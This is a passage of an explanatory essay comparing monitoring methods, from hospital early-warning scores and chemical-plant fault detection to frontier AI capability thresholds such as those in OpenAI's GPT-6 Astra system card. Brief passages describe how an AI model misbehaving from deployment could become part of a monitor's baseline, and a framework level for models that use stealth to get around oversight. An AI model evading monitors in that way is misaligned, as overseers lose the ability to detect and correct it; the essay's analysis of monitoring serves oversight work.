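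One extreme reading, a temperature of 35.0 °C or less, was rare but carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep single-sign triggers but set them at more extreme values. In 2017, the Royal College of Physicians cited the figures of 40% and 3% and stopped treating a single score of 3 as equivalent to a total of 5. It still recommended an urgent review for a single 3.

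Other comparisons give different results. *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* compares predictors by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a bad outcome has a higher score than one without, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In that study's patients, the NEWS total reached 0.652, compared with 0.569 for a single high NEWS component.

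By contrast, *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* claims that a system of single signs outperforms NEWS. According to its full title, this is partly because the system has a lower threshold for calling the team and uses a wider range of signs. Almost any monitor catches more patients with a lower threshold, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of calls constant.

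### Accuracy in Portsmouth and elsewhere

Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2013), in *The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients*, tested the original NEWS on 198,755 sets of readings from an admissions unit in Portsmouth. The area under the curve was 0.894 for death within 24 hours, 0.857 for unplanned intensive care, 0.722 for cardiac arrest and 0.873 for any of the three. The best of 33 older scores reached 0.834 for any of the three. To identify about three-quarters of the sets that preceded an event, staff would have had to respond to 17% of all sets using NEWS and 22% using the best older score.

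These results slightly overstate how well NEWS performs, because some of the same researchers had developed its predecessor on this database. They had adjusted the point bands by trial and error until the score predicted deaths as well as possible. A test at other hospitals is therefore more informative.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), the newest large comparison, tested four scores on 1.77 million past admissions at 21 American hospitals. For death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, NEWS reached 0.766, the machine-learned score eCARTv5 reached 0.834, and eCARTv5's forerunner, a simpler statistical formula, reached 0.775. Results were almost the same on 205,946 new admissions, with 0.828 for eCARTv5 and 0.767 for NEWS. NEWS had a higher figure in Portsmouth, but the difference doesn't come only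 from the change of hospital, because the researchers also defined the outcome differently.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) shows how such differences affect alarms. The researchers compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system, in which 16,693 patients deteriorated. The table includes a third score, the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic supplies with its hospital records software. The false alarm rate, calculated from the published counts, is the share of stays without deterioration in which the score raised at least one alarm. The researchers counted the lead time for a missed patient as zero hours.

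| Score and threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | False alarm rate | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 or more | 84% | 29% | 31 hours |
| eCARTv5, 94 or more | 84% | 17% | 22 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 or more | 82% | 31% | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 67% | 12% | 8 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 or more | 76% | 10% | 11 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 or more | 54% | 8% | 1 hour |

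A simple sum of points did about as well as Epic's proprietary model at the lower threshold and gave much earlier warning at the higher one. The best machine-learned score was clearly better than both. It raised about 40% fewer false alarms than NEWS while catching the same share of patients, but it caught them nine hours later. Churpek and Edelson, who helped develop eCARTv5, took part in both studies, so an independent comparison would be useful.

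### An Australian trial of emergency teams

A day's warning helps a patient only if staff respond to it. In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams, which any member of staff could call to a deteriorating patient, and 11 to carry on as usual. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports 8.7 calls for an emergency team per thousand admissions in the hospitals with the new teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per thousand with the new teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

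In the MERIT trial, staff were to call the team for a single extreme sign, such as a breathing rate above 36, a pulse above 140 or a systolic pressure below 90, or if they were seriously worried. The patient in the NEWS2 table would have met none of the numerical criteria. The trial did not test a composite score, so it can't show that earlier warnings based on several signs together are useless. The signs it relied on may have come too late for some patients.

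In the trial, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The other 70% also had the warning sign, so a better formula would not have helped them unless it also changed what staff did. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on the trial, adds that even 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a benefit. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell across the two groups of hospitals combined, which left less room for a difference between the groups.

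Later evidence on whether warning systems save lives is mixed. A 2021 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that early-warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths and unplanned intensive care, according to *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system*. Edelson and colleagues cite studies at several hospitals where deaths among high-risk patients fell after the hospitals introduced automated scores. In one study, patients also went to intensive care sooner and nurses checked vital signs more often, which makes it more plausible that the alarms contributed. But these studies show an association, and hospitals that install such a system may be improving in other ways too.

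### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals used another of Epic's products, a model that predicts sepsis from information in a patient's record. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised frequent false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

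Much of the gap may come from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that such codes are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also left out scores that flagged a patient only after a clinician had already intervened. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the model raises an alarm at one o'clock, the alarm is correct but gives the doctor no advance warning. Counting such alarms as successes overstates how much the model helps.

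A hospital that buys a composite score therefore needs to test it on its own patients, with its own definition of harm, and count only the warnings that arrive before staff have noticed the problem. NEWS has done better in such tests. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* covers 1.5 million stays at 28 American hospitals, where NEWS predicted deaths better than four other common scores. One reason may be that vital signs mean much the same everywhere, whereas billing codes and treatment habits differ between hospitals. Even so, the accuracy of NEWS within the Yale system ranged from 0.784 on one campus to 0.870 on another.

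### Why adding up the points works

NEWS has no terms for interactions, so two points for breathing rate count the same whether the pulse is normal or fast. This is less crude than it seems, even though the body's systems affect one another, because risk need not rise in proportion to the score. If each extra point doubles the risk, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks.

Suppose a patient with a total of zero has a risk r, and two abnormal readings are worth a and b points. The risk with both is then r × 2^(a+b), and the interaction is

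I = r × (2^a − 1) × (2^b − 1)

This is positive for any two abnormal readings. For the patient in the table, the separate effects of the five abnormal readings would add up to a risk of 8r, but the total score of 6 implies 64r. These figures assume that the doubling holds from zero up, while Jarvis and colleagues observed it only for totals between 3 and 5. The general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As with smoking and asbestos, the scale matters, because the points in a score can simply add up while the risk rises much faster than a sum.

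Adding also suits the way patients deteriorate. In the multiplicative storm index, one missing ingredient can make the score zero. A normal temperature doesn't make a dangerous blood pressure safe, so in NEWS it adds no points but doesn't lower the score. A single reading may also be high for a harmless reason, such as a fast pulse in a nervous patient. Serious illness tends to disturb several signs at once, and the total rises even when each disturbance is small.

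The points work this well only because their designers could check them against almost 200,000 sets of readings with known outcomes, and people who monitor AI have no comparable record.

Adding up separate scores fails when the meaning of one reading depends on another. The College built one such dependence into NEWS2. Some patients, often with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can harm them. For these patients the College added a second scale, on which a saturation of 97% scores 0 if the patient is breathing air and 3 if receiving oxygen. On the ordinary scale, 97% scores 0 in both cases.

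This interaction was sensible, but it did not make the score better at predicting harm. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* reports on 48,898 patients whose diagnoses put them at risk of this condition. The area under the curve for death within 24 hours was 0.860 with NEWS2 and 0.881 with the original NEWS. The change may still have been right, since its purpose was to discourage staff from giving too much oxygen, but a more realistic formula does not necessarily predict better.

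Other interactions involve facts that the score does not include. The College advises against using NEWS2 for children and pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to illness. It also calls the score potentially unreliable after a spinal cord injury, which can on its own disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that the total also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory tests. The total describes a single moment, so someone has to check the chart to see whether a patient with a total of 5 had 1 or 9 that morning.

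The machine-learned eCARTv5 can account for interactions between readings because it consists of many small decision trees, each of which can split patients by one reading and then apply a different cut-off for a second reading in each group. But it also uses 97 inputs, including age, laboratory results and recent trends, and its most important input is the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours. Churpek and colleagues did not fit such a model to the seven NEWS observations alone, so their comparison can't separate the improvement due to interactions from the improvement due to the additional information.

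Some deterioration may not show in the vital signs. NEWS was weakest at predicting cardiac arrest, and Smith and colleagues suggest that a patient with heart disease can have one without any abnormal readings beforehand.

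## Fault detection across the 52 variables of a chemical plant

Chemical plants seldom have enough accidents for engineers to check a score against known outcomes, as the designers of NEWS did. Engineers therefore often use methods that need only a record of normal operation. A computer learns from this record how the readings usually vary together, and the monitor raises an alarm when new readings don't fit the pattern. Of the methods covered so far, these come closest to the weather-station image, because they can detect an unusual combination of readings even when each one is within its own limit.

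Engineers usually compare fault detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It imitates a real industrial process, with details altered to protect trade secrets (Chiang and Braatz, 2002, *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*). Gases react to form two liquid products, and the rest of the plant separates them and returns unused gas to the reactor. The standard data contain 52 variables, recorded every three minutes. Of these, 41 are measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, and 11 are settings that the automatic controllers adjust, such as valve positions.

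In a standard test, the plant runs normally for 8 hours, then one of 21 faults begins and lasts for the remaining 40 hours. The faults include a lost feed, warmer cooling water, a sticking valve and several whose causes the simulation's author kept secret. The detection rate is the share of observations after the fault begins that trigger an alarm. With one observation every three minutes, a false alarm rate of 1% means about five false alarms a day.

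### Hotelling's T²

The first step is to standardise each reading, by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A standardised reading of 1.8 is therefore 1.8 standard deviations above average. The next step is to calculate from the fault-free data how strongly each pair of readings is correlated. Hotelling's T² then combines the readings into one squared distance from the average, which takes those correlations into account. For two standardised readings z1 and z2 with correlation r, the formula is

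T² = (z1² − 2 × r × z1 × z2 + z2²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1.8 standard deviations above average, T² is 0.648 / 0.19, or about 3.4. If one is 1.8 above and the other 1.8 below, T² is 12.312 / 0.19, or 64.8. If readings are normally distributed, T² exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time in normal operation. With 9.2 as the limit, the second pair would be flagged and the first would not. A separate limit of two standard deviations on each indicator would flag neither pair.

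An equivalent form of the formula shows where the large number comes from:

T² = (z1 + z2)² / (2 + 2r) + (z1 − z2)² / (2 − 2r)

Each term divides a squared quantity by its normal variance (the square of its standard deviation). With a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the readings has a variance of 3.8 and the difference a variance of 0.2. Two readings of 1.8 give a sum of 3.6, which is ordinary. Readings of 1.8 and −1.8 give a difference of 3.6, about eight times its standard deviation. If the indicators were uncorrelated, T² would be 6.5 for both pairs and neither would raise an alarm.

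The limit of 9.2 assumes that the averages and correlations are known exactly. Engineers have to estimate them, and the fewer normal observations they have, the higher they must set the limit to keep the same false alarm rate. With 20 observations, the 99% limit for two indicators rises to about 13.3, which would still catch the pair with opposite signs but not a milder break in the pattern.

### Principal components and the residual

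T² becomes unreliable with many variables. Fifty-two variables have 1,326 pairwise correlations, and if some readings nearly duplicate others, small errors in the correlations can cause large errors in T². Rato and Reis (2013), in *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, judge the simple version of T² suitable for about a dozen variables or fewer. For larger systems, engineers usually begin with principal component analysis, which replaces the readings with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most in normal operation. Each later one varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it.

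In the example with two indicators, the first component is proportional to their sum and accounts for 95% of the variation, while the second is proportional to their difference and accounts for the other 5%. An engineer who wanted to simplify the data would keep the first and drop the second. T² calculated from the first component alone is zero for readings of 1.8 and −1.8, because they cancel out in the sum. The difference between the readings, which made the pair suspicious, appears only in the dropped component.

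Engineers therefore add a second statistic, Q, to measure the variation that the kept components leave out. They reconstruct the readings from those components and add up the squared differences between the actual and reconstructed values. For readings of 1.8 and −1.8, the reconstruction is 0 and 0, so Q is 1.8² + (−1.8)², or 6.48, which is above its 99% limit of about 0.66 in this example. T² responds mainly to unusually large movements along the normal pattern, while Q responds mainly to readings that break the relations between variables. For the Tennessee Eastman data, Rato and Reis kept 17 components and used Q to monitor the remaining variation.

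Combining the readings avoids the build-up of false alarms that comes from giving each variable its own limit. If 52 independent variables each had a false alarm rate of 1%, at least one would raise an alarm in 41% of normal observations. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, each limit would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations from the average.

But a joint measure can make a fault that affects just one variable harder to detect. With 52 independent variables, T² averages 52 in normal operation and its 99% limit is about 79. If one variable shifts by four standard deviations, the average rises only to 68. T² would detect the shift in about 20% of observations, while separate limits at 3.7 standard deviations would detect it in about 60%. The joint measure has an advantage only if the fault disturbs several variables or breaks a strong correlation.

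A fault in one part of a large system can also be hard to detect if the monitoring method assumes that variables have straight-line relations. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) used ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman plant and introduced each fault into just one of them. Monitoring by principal components, which describe only straight-line relations, missed every simulated fault, while methods that allow for curved relations did not. The paper attributes the failure to the plant's control loops, which probably make the relations curved.

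### Detection rates for the standard faults

Chiang and Braatz compare separate and joint monitoring fairly directly. Their measure for single variables compares each variable's recent average, range and distribution with its normal behaviour. Their measure for pairs calculates T² for two variables that should be related according to a map of cause and effect in the plant. Rato and Reis later used simulations from Braatz's research group to test T², Q and their own method, which predicts present readings from past ones and applies a T² test to the prediction errors.

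The table gives detection rates from both studies. The single-variable and pair measures come from Chiang and Braatz, and the other three come from Rato and Reis, who adjusted every limit to give a 1% false alarm rate on separate fault-free data.

| Fault | Single variables | Pairs | T² on components | Q | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water temperature, step | 100% | 100% | 22% | 98% | 100% |
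| 5: condenser cooling water temperature, step | 99% | 100% | 26% | 22% | 100% |
| 6: loss of feed A | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10: temperature of feed C, random variation | 83% | 85% | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| 16: unknown | 75% | 91% | 17% | 14% | 98% |
| 18: unknown | 89% | 91% | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| 19: unknown | 93% | 56% | 12% | 6% | 97% |
| 3: temperature of feed D, step | 11% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
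| 9: temperature of feed D, random variation | 10% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 15: condenser cooling valve, sticking | 23% | 18% | 4% | 1% | 39% |
| False alarm rate | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These results don't show that joint monitoring is better in general. Across all 21 faults, the single-variable measure missed 17% of faulty observations and the pair measure missed 21%. The pair measure did much better on fault 16 and much worse on fault 19. An alarm triggered by either measure missed 14%, but its false alarm rate was 4.6%, or about 22 a day.

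Using past readings seems to matter at least as much as combining variables. The single-variable measure uses a window of recent observations, while ordinary T² and Q use only the present ones. On fault 19, the single-variable measure had a detection rate of 93%, compared with 12% for T². Its higher false alarm rate can't explain a gap that large. Rato and Reis's method uses both past readings and the relations between variables, and it did best on most faults, although its inventors ran the test and an independent one would be more convincing.

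Fault 6 can be detected early with a single flow meter, without combining variables. When feed A stops, its flow drops to zero and the controller opens the valve fully. Chiang and Braatz's measure identified that valve as the source within 15 minutes, when it was still the only abnormal variable. After two hours, 21 of the 52 variables were abnormal. Early warning is valuable because the reactor pressure eventually rises to its safety limit.

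Fault 18 is harder to detect. Chiang and Braatz found that all 52 variables stayed normal for about five hours after it began. Two temperatures around the separator then became abnormal, and an hour later 27 variables were abnormal. All five measures in the table missed roughly 10% of the faulty observations, or about four hours' worth if most of the misses came at the start. No way of combining the readings gave a clearly earlier warning, perhaps because the fault had not yet affected any of the readings.

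Faults 3 and 9 went almost undetected, and the best measure raised an alarm for only 39% of the observations with fault 15. Q did about as well on fault 3 as a monitor that raised alarms at random on 1% of observations. Russell, Chiang and Braatz had examined two other methods that also use past readings in *Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis* (2000). Rato and Reis note that these methods, like ordinary principal components, failed on the same three faults.

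Some faults are hard to see partly because of the controllers. Chiang and Braatz point out that a control loop may bring a variable back to its target while the fault persists. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a case in which the measurements returned to normal but some of the settings stayed outside their normal range. An operator who watched only the measurements would conclude that the fault was over. The adjustments a controller makes to keep a reading normal can therefore be a better indicator of a fault than the reading itself.

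### A comparison from 2026

Newer studies do not settle whether joint monitoring is better. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared four joint methods with a simple baseline, a separate limit for each sensor at three standard deviations, on 17 faults, leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15. The separate limits scored higher than a form of principal-component monitoring on all 17. The best method overall predicted each variable from all the others and raised an alarm when the combined prediction error was too large. It scored higher than the separate limits on every fault except fault 11, which involves random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water.

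| Accuracy on | Separate limits | Principal components | Each variable predicted from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 5 | 41% | 16% | 100% |
| Fault 10 | 49% | 19% | 66% |
| Fault 11 | 72% | 48% | 70% |
| Fault 16 | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| Fault 19 | 42% | 9% | 69% |

Accuracy here means the share of all observations that a method classified correctly, which is a poor measure of fault detection. If the faults lasted for the usual 40 of 48 hours, an alarm that always sounded would score 83%, and one that never sounded would score 17%. Principal components scored 9% on fault 19, which would then require false alarms in at least 47% of normal observations. This is so far from the other studies' results that the timing or the labels may have been different. Ammar Khodja and colleagues do not report the false alarm rates or delays that would explain the difference.

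Good results on the simulator may also not carry over to real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) cites a benchmark of thirty methods on the Tennessee Eastman process and two pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those commonly published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

More complex methods do not reliably improve on principal components either. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, tested a widely used neural network on data from 28 computer servers, which are more like AI systems than a chemical plant is. Principal components performed about as well as the network when the same rules were used to set limits for both.

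### Slow drift

A fault that develops slowly may never produce a single set of clearly abnormal readings. Pilario and Cao warn in *Canonical Variate Dissimilarity Analysis for Process Incipient Fault Detection* that standard measures may not be sensitive enough for such faults, which can grow into an emergency. The usual remedy is to add up small deviations over time.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this for one indicator. For a standardised reading x, the upper sum after each observation is

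new C = max(0, old C + x − k)

The constant k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect. In normal operation x is below k more often than not, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the average of x rises above k and stays there, the sum grows until it crosses a threshold. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

A cumulative sum can detect a small shift much sooner than a fixed limit. If the average shifts by half a standard deviation, a fixed limit at three standard deviations would take about 155 observations on average to detect it, while a cumulative sum with k = 0.25 and a threshold of 8 would take about 29. Both monitors average about 370 normal observations between false alarms. At one observation every three minutes, the delay falls from nearly eight hours to about an hour and a half. This calculation assumes that successive readings are independent, which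 they seldom are in a chemical plant.

For several indicators, engineers can apply T² to moving averages. A multivariate exponentially weighted moving average might give the newest reading a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. Averaging reduces the normal variance to 0.1 / 1.9, or about a nineteenth, of its original value, so a lasting deviation stands out more. If the two indicators with a correlation of 0.9 settle at 0.4 and −0.4, T² is only 3.2 for the readings but eventually reaches about 61 for the moving averages. With a smaller weight for new readings, the method would detect smaller shifts but react more slowly to large ones.

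Change-point tests check whether the data before some moment differ from the data after it. For each possible moment, a computer compares the averages, variances or correlations on either side, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference is too big to be plausibly due to chance. The alarm threshold has to allow for the number of moments tested, since even normal data will appear to change somewhere. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) applied change detection to the Tennessee Eastman process and found that the threshold is hard to set when successive readings resemble one another.

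Cumulative sums can detect the three difficult faults, but only slowly. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever first applied a joint cumulative sum to all the plant's measurements, and it missed all three. They then used their knowledge of the plant to choose one variable for each fault. For fault 3, they chose the flow of cooling water to the reactor, because the controller has to change it to keep the temperature steady. They also combined the three variables' cumulative sums into one T² statistic. The table gives the average detection delay in hours.

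| Fault | Sum for the chosen variable | T² of the three sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 127 | 102 |
| 9 | 8 | 276 |
| 15 | 41 | 90 |

Combining the sums made detection somewhat faster for fault 3 and much slower for the other two. When faults 3 and 15 occurred together, the combined measure took 41 hours, the same as the separate sum for fault 15 alone. Bin Shams and colleagues favour the combined measure mainly because it gives operators one chart to watch instead of three. They do not report false alarm rates, and they chose the variables already knowing which faults they were looking for. Most of the delays are longer than the 40 hours that a fault lasts in the standard test, which helps to explain why other methods did poorly on these faults.

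Bin Shams and colleagues reduced the delay in detecting fault 15 by adjusting the controller of the condenser's cooling water. This also made the water flow more variable, which can increase wear on the valve.

### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Some systems change gradually up to a point and then shift abruptly to a different state. A lake, for example, may stay clear for years as nutrients build up and then turn murky within a season. Near such a tipping point, a system often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This slowing could provide a warning while the average reading is still normal.

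In a simple model, each deviation from normal equals a times the previous deviation, plus a random shock with variance s². Here a is the autocorrelation, the correlation between successive readings, and the variance of the readings is s² / (1 − a²). If recovery slows so that a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from about 1.3 s² to 5.3 s². In theory, rising variance together with rising autocorrelation indicates that the system is becoming less stable.

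Variance and autocorrelation can both rise for reasons other than an approaching tipping point. If the shocks to a system double in size, its variance quadruples, although the system is no less stable. In the Tennessee Eastman plant, a sticking valve makes the flow of cooling water more variable. Bin Shams and colleagues use this to detect fault 15 and don't suggest that the plant is near a tipping point. Autocorrelation also depends on the time between readings. If it is 0.9 for readings three minutes apart, it is only 0.59 for readings fifteen minutes apart, so switching to a faster sensor can raise it and create a false warning even when the plant hasn't changed.

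Detecting the signs also takes a lot of data. An analyst needs roughly 550 readings from each of the two periods to tell apart autocorrelations of 0.5 and 0.6 with reasonable confidence. With weekly readings, each period would last more than ten years. A shorter record can show a rise or fall by chance, particularly if the analyst tries several indicators and periods.

Even with plenty of data, a sudden shock can push a system into a different state without first slowing its recovery from small disturbances. The loss of feed A in the chemical plant is such a shock, and data on the plant's earlier recoveries would not predict it. Rising variance and autocorrelation may justify investigating a system that someone already believes has a tipping point, but they are weak grounds for an alarm in other systems. Their absence is not evidence that a system is safe.

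### Unusual readings and dangerous ones

T² and Q measure how unusual a set of readings is, and unusual readings may be harmless. Suppose the two indicators with a correlation of 0.9 are the pressure and temperature of a reactor, and both rise to 2.7 standard deviations above average. Because the two usually rise together, T² is only 7.7 and no alarm sounds. Separate 99% limits, at about 2.6 standard deviations, would raise an alarm for each. Readings of 1.8 and −1.8 give a T² more than eight times as high, though the cause might be only a faulty thermometer.

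Chemical plants therefore also have limits on single indicators, based on physical danger rather than on what is normal. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses a version of the Tennessee Eastman process in which the plant shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals or its temperature reaches 175 °C. The paper's test cases also include some where the right response is to leave the plant alone.

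Unlike the points in an additive score such as NEWS, T² is not based on any record of harm, so someone still has to decide whether an alarm matters. A machine-learned monitor may give them little help. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that detected faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant and learned which sensors to consider together. They compared the learned links with 22 pairs of sensors that are related in the plant's design. The network did not recover all 22 pairs under any of the several settings tested, so its links were not a reliable guide to the cause of a fault.

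All these methods also assume one stable normal state, but a plant may have several. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers versions of the Tennessee Eastman process that make its two products in different proportions, such as 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. Flow rates, pressures and temperatures differ between versions. A monitor trained on only one version will raise false alarms when the plant switches to another.

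Learning a single pattern from all the versions together creates the opposite problem. The graph-network study by Ammar Khodja and colleagues describes how the range of normal behaviour becomes so wide that moderate faults fit inside it. Suppose the difference between the two indicators averages 0 in one mode and 2 in another, with a variance of 0.2 in both. In the first mode, a difference of −1.5 contributes 2.25 / 0.2, or about 11, to T², which is enough to raise an alarm. If the monitor has learned from equal amounts of data from both modes, the average difference is 1 and the variance is 1.2, so the same reading contributes only 6.25 / 1.2, or about 5. Learning a separate pattern for each mode would solve this, but engineers would need enough normal data from every mode and would have to know which mode the plant is in.

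AI systems may change modes much more often than a chemical plant does. If a company monitors an agent's error rate, the length of its reasoning and how often it uses each tool, a new model, a new tool or a new group of customers could change all of these readings and the correlations between them. A company that handles thousands of tasks an hour could learn the new pattern within a day, but it would have no reliable baseline until then. And if a new model misbehaved from the start, the new baseline would include the misbehaviour, so the monitor would treat it as normal.

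## Safety thresholds for frontier AI and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, mostly rely on fixed limits for single indicators, much as a chemical plant shuts down at a set reactor pressure. Their safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve.

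### Thresholds for each type of danger

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of AI. In each category, a model can reach a level called High or a more dangerous one, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, explains how the company applies these levels. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

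A model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI keeps the categories separate but considers the results of several tests together within each one. It gave Astra four tests of the laboratory knowledge a novice would need, each with an indicative threshold.

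| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above three of the four thresholds and treated it as High as a precaution, though no formula required this. OpenAI believes the last two tests may no longer be hard enough to be useful. Without them, Astra would be above one threshold and below the other.

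The third test also shows how the meaning of one measurement can depend on another. Astra scored below the threshold when only its correct answers counted, and above it when OpenAI also counted refusals as correct. A low score can mean that a model doesn't know the answer or that its safety training stops it from giving one. If OpenAI had looked only at the raw score, better safety training would have made the model appear less capable.

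Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also treats dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research separately. It adds regular risk reports, in which Anthropic is supposed to discuss a model's abilities, how they could cause harm and the existing safeguards together.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other areas. In the September 2025 version, one level concerns models that might undermine human control. It depends on both situational awareness (how well a model understands the setting it is running in) and stealth (how well it can get around basic oversight). This comes close to a joint threshold, although the framework describes the level in words rather than test scores.

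### Computing power and the EU's wider criteria

The European Union's AI Act starts from the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to measure. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

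The Commission makes that decision using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the model's size, its training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is also a criterion.

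The Annex therefore covers exposure as well as hazard, which partly answers the complaint by Zanotti and colleagues that the Act defines risk too narrowly. It gives the criteria no weights, so the Commission has to judge them together without a formula. This judgement matters mainly for smaller models, because by outside estimates the leading ones have exceeded the computing threshold for years. For the same reason, the threshold can't distinguish a safe frontier model from a dangerous one. It determines which developers have extra duties, and those developers must then assess the risks themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company does this for models with systemic risk, including some it uses only internally.

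### The case for separate thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues for stating the largest acceptable risk before training a model, because this makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever the model does is acceptable. A developer that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what that level is or whether it has risen.

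Outsiders can also check a separate threshold more easily than an overall judgment. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, but a court could more easily decide whether a company ignored a stated limit than whether it weighed a dozen test results sensibly.

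A composite score would let good results offset bad ones. Suppose a company gave each model 0 to 10 danger points on each of four indicators and refused to release any model with more than 20 points in total. A model with 9 points for cyberattacks and 3 for each of the others would have a total of 18 and pass. With a separate limit of 8 for cyberattacks, it would fail whatever its other results were. Under a composite score, a company in a hurry could also work on whichever indicator was easiest to improve, or argue for different weights, and there are too few records of past harm to show that its weights are wrong.

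The written frameworks are much looser than this argument assumes. The same assessment graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and most companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The grades cover only what the companies wrote, and their practice could be better or worse.

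A company can also change its limits. The assessment found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still deciding whether Astra was Critical, it announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

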